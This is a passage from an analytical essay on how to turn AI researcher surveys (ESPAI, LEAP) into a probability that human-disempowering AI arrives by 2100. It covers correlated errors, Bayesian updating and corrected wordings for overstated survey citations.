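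Superforecasters' agreement with experts about AGI means more because they had some reason to disagree. They earned their status by forecasting mostly geopolitical events, so they have less reason than AI researchers to believe AI is important. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they did about as well overall as subject experts on 38 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics that had resolved by mid-2025. On most LEAP questions where they differed from experts, they expected less progress. Yet they gave the same 80% chance as experts that AGI would arrive before 2100, and a slightly earlier year for its arrival.

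That is some evidence that researchers' dates don't come only from enthusiasm for their own field. The evidence would be stronger if superforecasters had reached their view independently. A reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites an earlier survey in which superforecasters' median year for AGI was 2081. The definitions may differ, but the shift to 2047 suggests that they have been responding to much the same news as everyone else.

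## Turning a survey result into a probability for the premise

An argument like Dung's needs a probability that advanced AI will arrive by 2100. The closest ESPAI forecasts are for HLMI and FAOL, so a reader using the survey has to start from one of them and adjust for the difference.

### What the survey gives for 2100

On the HLMI question, the 50% year was well before 2100 in every ESPAI round, including 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey. On the FAOL question, the 50% year was 2136 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. It fell before 2100 only in the 2024 survey, when it was 2098.

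The probability of FAOL by 2100 probably rose by only a few points between the last two surveys, even though the date by which it has a 50% chance moved from after 2100 to before it. In the 2023 forecast, FAOL had a 20% chance by 2051 and a 50% chance by 2116, which works out to about 45% by 2100. The 2024 forecast must be slightly above 50% for the same year. An author who checks only which side of 2100 the 50% date falls on might think that researchers changed their minds.

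The 2023 forecast puts the probability of HLMI by 2100 at a little under 80%, though this figure depends partly on extending fitted curves past the last date on the questionnaire. Portfolio gives no 2100 figure for the 2024 survey, but 80% is a reasonable guess, since the year in which the probability reaches 50% moved by only five years. Researchers drawn from the same list therefore give the stand-in for the premise a probability of about 80% or about 50%, depending on which question they happened to be asked.

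The result also depends on how the answers are combined. Adamczewski's pooled forecast, which follows the median respondent instead of the mean, reaches about 77% by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 80% to AGI before 2100, using a definition that excludes physical work. Neither figure is a reason to ignore the 45%, but it is at the low end of the estimates one can get from recent polls.

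### From the stand-in to the premise

HLMI could arrive without any AI being able to disempower humanity, and such an AI could exist before HLMI does. A reader can allow for both possibilities with two further probabilities. Let *h* be the chance that the event in the survey happens by 2100, *a* the chance that the premise is true if it does, and *b* the chance that the premise is true if it doesn't. The probability of the premise is then

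$$P = h\,a + (1-h)\,b$$

Suppose Dana uses the HLMI question and, like Dung, thinks superhuman ability in a few fields would be enough. Emil uses the FAOL question and thinks defeating humanity would be much harder than outworking it. All their numbers for *a* and *b* are invented.

| | Dana | Emil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey figure for 2100 (*h*) | 80% (HLMI) | 50% (FAOL) |
| Premise true if the event happens (*a*) | 95% | 80% |
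| Premise true if it doesn't (*b*) | 70% | 20% |
| Probability of the premise | 90% | 50% |

Most of the difference between Dana's and Emil's probabilities comes from *a* and *b*, not from the survey. If Dana switched to the FAOL question and kept her other numbers, her probability would fall only from 90% to about 83%. If Emil switched to the HLMI question, his would rise from 50% to 68%. The result changes by the change in *h* multiplied by *a* − *b*, so the survey matters less to readers who think disempowerment depends less on full human-level ability. It would make no difference to someone who thought the premise equally likely with or without HLMI.

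Respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume no major disruption to science, so Dana also has to allow for one. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that a war or similar disaster will prevent such AI this century, her 90% falls to 81%. She could instead keep the 90% by assuming no such disaster, but then the argument's conclusion would depend on that assumption too.

### Through the other four premises

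If a reader gives each of Dung's four later premises 0.8, assuming the earlier ones are true, they multiply to

$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

Dana's 0.9 for the first premise then gives a probability of about 0.37 that all five premises are true, and Emil's 0.5 gives about 0.20. These are lower bounds on the probability of Dung's conclusion. Dana's is nearly twice Emil's, although they agree about the later premises.

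A probability of 0.8 for the last premise is too low, because that premise is close to true by definition. Using 1 instead raises the results to about 0.46 and 0.26. The ratio between them stays the same, because the probability of the first premise multiplies those of all the later premises.

Readers who change the probability of the first premise should also check whether their later numbers still make sense, because a forecast with later dates can lower the probability of the second premise too. If AI of this kind becomes possible in 2040, companies and governments have sixty years to build it before 2100, but if it becomes possible in 2095 they have only five, and 0.8 for the second premise looks high. The effect is small for the 2023 FAOL forecast, because most of its 45% probability falls before 2090.

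### How many opinions 2,778 answers are worth

Dana and Emil took the survey's number as their own probability for HLMI or FAOL, as many authors do. A large sample makes a forecast more accurate only to the extent that its members make different mistakes, so the survey's size alone doesn't justify this, even though 2,778 researchers answered in 2023 and 1,714 of them forecast when HLMI would arrive.

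Suppose that each respondent's forecast has an error with variance *σ*², and that the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the error in the average of *n* forecasts is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr)$$

If the errors were independent, averaging *m* forecasts would give a variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent forecasters whose average would be as accurate:

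$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

The table compares ESPAI 2023 with the 29 highly cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, as if every respondent had dated HLMI.

| Correlation between errors | 29 answers are worth | 2,778 answers are worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 29 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 97 |
| 0.05 | 12 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.2, 2,778 answers carry about as much information as five independent ones. The correct count of 1,714 also gives about five, and so would a million, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation.

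A correlation of 0.2 arises if all researchers share an error of typically 10 years and each adds a personal error of typically 20. Two such researchers could easily disagree by decades, so a correlation this low doesn't require researchers to think alike. The wide disagreement among ESPAI respondents is a reason to think the correlation is well below 1.

Nobody can measure *r* from the answers alone, because a shared error moves every answer in the same direction and so doesn't change how far apart they are. But respondents do seem to have been reacting to the same things. Grace and colleagues describe the year before the 2023 survey as eventful, citing the launch of ChatGPT, two widely signed open letters about AI safety and the first moves by governments to regulate AI. The average forecast for HLMI moved by 13 years. If researchers had each been following separate evidence, much of the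 movement should have cancelled out. They may have been right to react as they did, but if they overreacted, their forecasts share that error.

Answers from language models are an extreme case. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to ESPAI's question about extinction or similar disempowerment. Kauk warns that these answers are not independent judgments, since they probably reflect the models' training data, which includes published expert polls. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.9, all 241 answers would carry about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. They would also add almost nothing to the researchers' survey, because they partly repeat it.

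None of this affects an author who only reports what researchers think, since a researcher who got a belief from a colleague still holds it.

### Updating a starting probability

A reader who already has a view about the premise can treat the survey as one piece of evidence and use Bayes' rule to work out how far to move. Let *A* be the premise and *S* the survey result, and write ¬*A* for the premise being false. The rule is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

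$$\frac{P(A \mid S)}{P(\neg A \mid S)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)} \times \frac{P(S \mid A)}{P(S \mid \neg A)}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the survey result if the premise is true divided by its probability if the premise is false. The answers support the premise only if researchers would have been less likely to give them in a world where such AI is out of reach this century.

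Researchers might have given much the same answers even if advanced AI were out of reach until 2100. People who expect AI to succeed are more likely to become AI researchers, and forecasters have favored dates a few decades away since the 1950s. Whatever delays AI may also be something nobody has met yet. If it were going to stop progress in 2060, researchers in 2024 would still see the same rising trends.

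Suppose, then, that the survey had a 90% chance of producing an HLMI date well before 2100 if the premise is true and a 75% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.2. For a reader who started at 30%, this raises the odds from 0.43 to 0.51, which is a probability of 34%. The table also includes a higher ratio of 3, for someone who thinks the survey had only a 30% chance of producing such a date if the premise is false.

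| Starting probability | After a ratio of 1.2 | After a ratio of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 12% | 25% |
| 30% | 34% | 56% |
| 50% | 55% | 75% |
| 70% | 74% | 88% |

The rule can also be used in reverse to test whether someone is deferring too much to the survey. To go from 30% to the survey's 80%, a reader needs a likelihood ratio of about 9.3. They would have to believe the result was more than nine times as probable if the premise is true as if it is false, which is hard to reconcile with the reasons just given. Someone who started at 50% would need a ratio of 4.

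Ignoring the correlation between respondents would make the survey look like overwhelming evidence. If each researcher's early date had a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and all 1,714 answers were independent, the combined ratio would be a number with 136 digits, and no reader could reasonably doubt the premise. Five independent answers would give a combined ratio of about 2.5, which would raise a reader's probability for the premise from 30% to 52%.

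The update should also take into account the FAOL date from the same survey. A FAOL date near or after 2100 is what one might expect if the premise is false, so the two dates together probably give a ratio closer to 1 than the HLMI date alone would. The ratio should also be closer to 1 for a reader whose starting probability already reflects the success of larger models, since the respondents had seen that success too. A reader who has already taken the 2023 survey into account should update on the 2024 survey only for what was new in it.

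### Are the guesses evidence at all?

Some critics would say that even a ratio of 1.2 is too generous, because AI experts have no valid technical basis for predicting the future of AI. An engineer can estimate the probability that a pump will fail from records of similar pumps, but nobody has comparable records for the invention of HLMI. Portfolio makes a similar point about the survey's answers on extinction, which are expert estimates of an unprecedented risk, not probabilities calculated from measured frequencies.

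The disagreement among experts supports the critics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in a 2025 survey a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. This event is far better defined than HLMI, because the problems are written down and mathematicians can check a proof. If experts had a reliable method for such predictions, their answers would probably be closer together.

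Katja Grace replies to the objection in her *FAQ* for AI Impacts. She recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates and doesn't claim that they are reliable, but she gives two reasons for wanting to hear them anyway.

Her first reason is that people have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. That would be reassuring if it were true, but the survey shows that many researchers are uncertain, which is a reason to investigate the risk seriously. Her argument holds even if every answer is a guess and only a few researchers are worried. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers for their single biggest worry about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. They take this as a corrective to the attention such risks receive, but 3% of the roughly 3,700 people who answered is still more than a hundred researchers, and others may worry about existential risk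 without putting it first.

For the arrival premise, however, this reason does little. Someone can accept it while giving the premise any probability from 5% to 95%.

Grace's second reason is that people can't avoid guessing. A government that decides whether to speed up a technology or regulate it carefully is guessing how large the benefits and harms will be, even if no official writes down a probability. She would prefer a trustworthy quantitative model where one exists, but where none does, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever has to decide.

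This is a good answer to anyone who would dismiss the survey and rely on their own impression of AI instead. Its weak point is the word "better", because the need to guess doesn't show that researchers guess well. The evidence that they do is mostly their modest success at forecasting narrower tasks over a few years. The exact probability also matters less when a government can choose a policy that works tolerably whether AI arrives in 2040 or 2140, as it sometimes can by funding research into how to test AI systems.

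Unlike a government, a philosopher doesn't have to take a position on the first premise. A philosopher can argue that if people can build such AI by 2100, disempowerment is likely, and leave readers to judge whether people can build it by then. A philosopher who asserts the premise has chosen to make a forecast and can't excuse a weak source by saying that guesses are unavoidable.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for predictions at all and would rather have them reflect on their own field. Such reflection wouldn't give an author a probability for the premise.

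If the critics are right that researchers have no basis for their dates, the likelihood ratio is 1, and by Bayes' rule the survey leaves every reader's probability unchanged. A critic who dismisses the survey and concludes that advanced AI is unlikely this century therefore needs a separate argument for that conclusion. Grace and the critics disagree much less than they seem to, since she too advises against acting on the exact numbers and says that the better response is often urgent, more dedicated analysis.

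### Three citations, overstated and corrected

Most overstated citations leave out words from the survey question. When the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its claim about a 23% chance of rapid progress, it restored the question's wording, both in the report and in *Introducing LEAP*, its forum post announcing the panel. Restoring the question's wording also works for citations of ESPAI.

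The first example is close to the headline of VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*:

> There is a 50% chance that AI will beat humans at all tasks within 20 years.

The article itself goes on to explain HLMI and FAOL and gives a forecast for each. The headline alone leaves out that the 50% is an average of researchers' opinions. A careful author could write:

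In October 2023, 1,714 authors at leading AI venues forecast when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming no major disruption to science. Their averaged forecast reached 50% in 2047, but the date was 2040 among those asked for years and 2057 among those asked for probabilities. Across this question and a similar one about occupations, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities between 1% and 60% for 2048.

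To keep the main text short, an author can move the formats and the spread to a footnote. The words "their averaged forecast" and the definition should stay in the text, because the sentence would mean something different without them.

The second example has several mistakes in one line:

> A 2026 survey found that 1,580 AI researchers now expect human-level AI by 2042.

The researchers answered in December 2024, so "now" is wrong, and 1,580 is the number in the whole analysis, not the number who dated HLMI. "Expect" hides the fact that 2042 is only the year of an even chance. "Human-level AI" could mean almost anything. The corrected version also includes the other date from the survey:

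In ESPAI's December 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, the averaged forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2042. The 50% date for machines doing the same in every occupation was 2098. Some respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and others gave probabilities for fixed years. In the 2023 survey, the middle half of respondents put the probability of automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

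The spread comes from the earlier survey because Portfolio reports none for the 2024 dates, and the sentence says which year it belongs to.

The last example is the one that an argument like Dung's would tempt an author to write:

> Thousands of experts confirm that AI capable of disempowering humanity can be built by 2100.

Here the problem is the capability as well as the certainty, because no wording taken from the HLMI or FAOL question will make it a question about disempowerment. The correction has to admit this:

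ESPAI's October 2023 survey asked about two events related to AI's ability to disempower humanity, but not when AI would have that ability. The averaged forecasts for 2100 were just under 80% for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers (1,714 respondents) and about 45% for every occupation becoming automatable (774 respondents). Both figures combine two answer formats and rely partly on extrapolation, and many individual forecasts for 2100 were close to 0% or 100%.

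The next sentence should give the author's own probability for the premise and the reasons it is higher or lower than these figures. The author is responsible for those reasons, since the respondents never considered the question.
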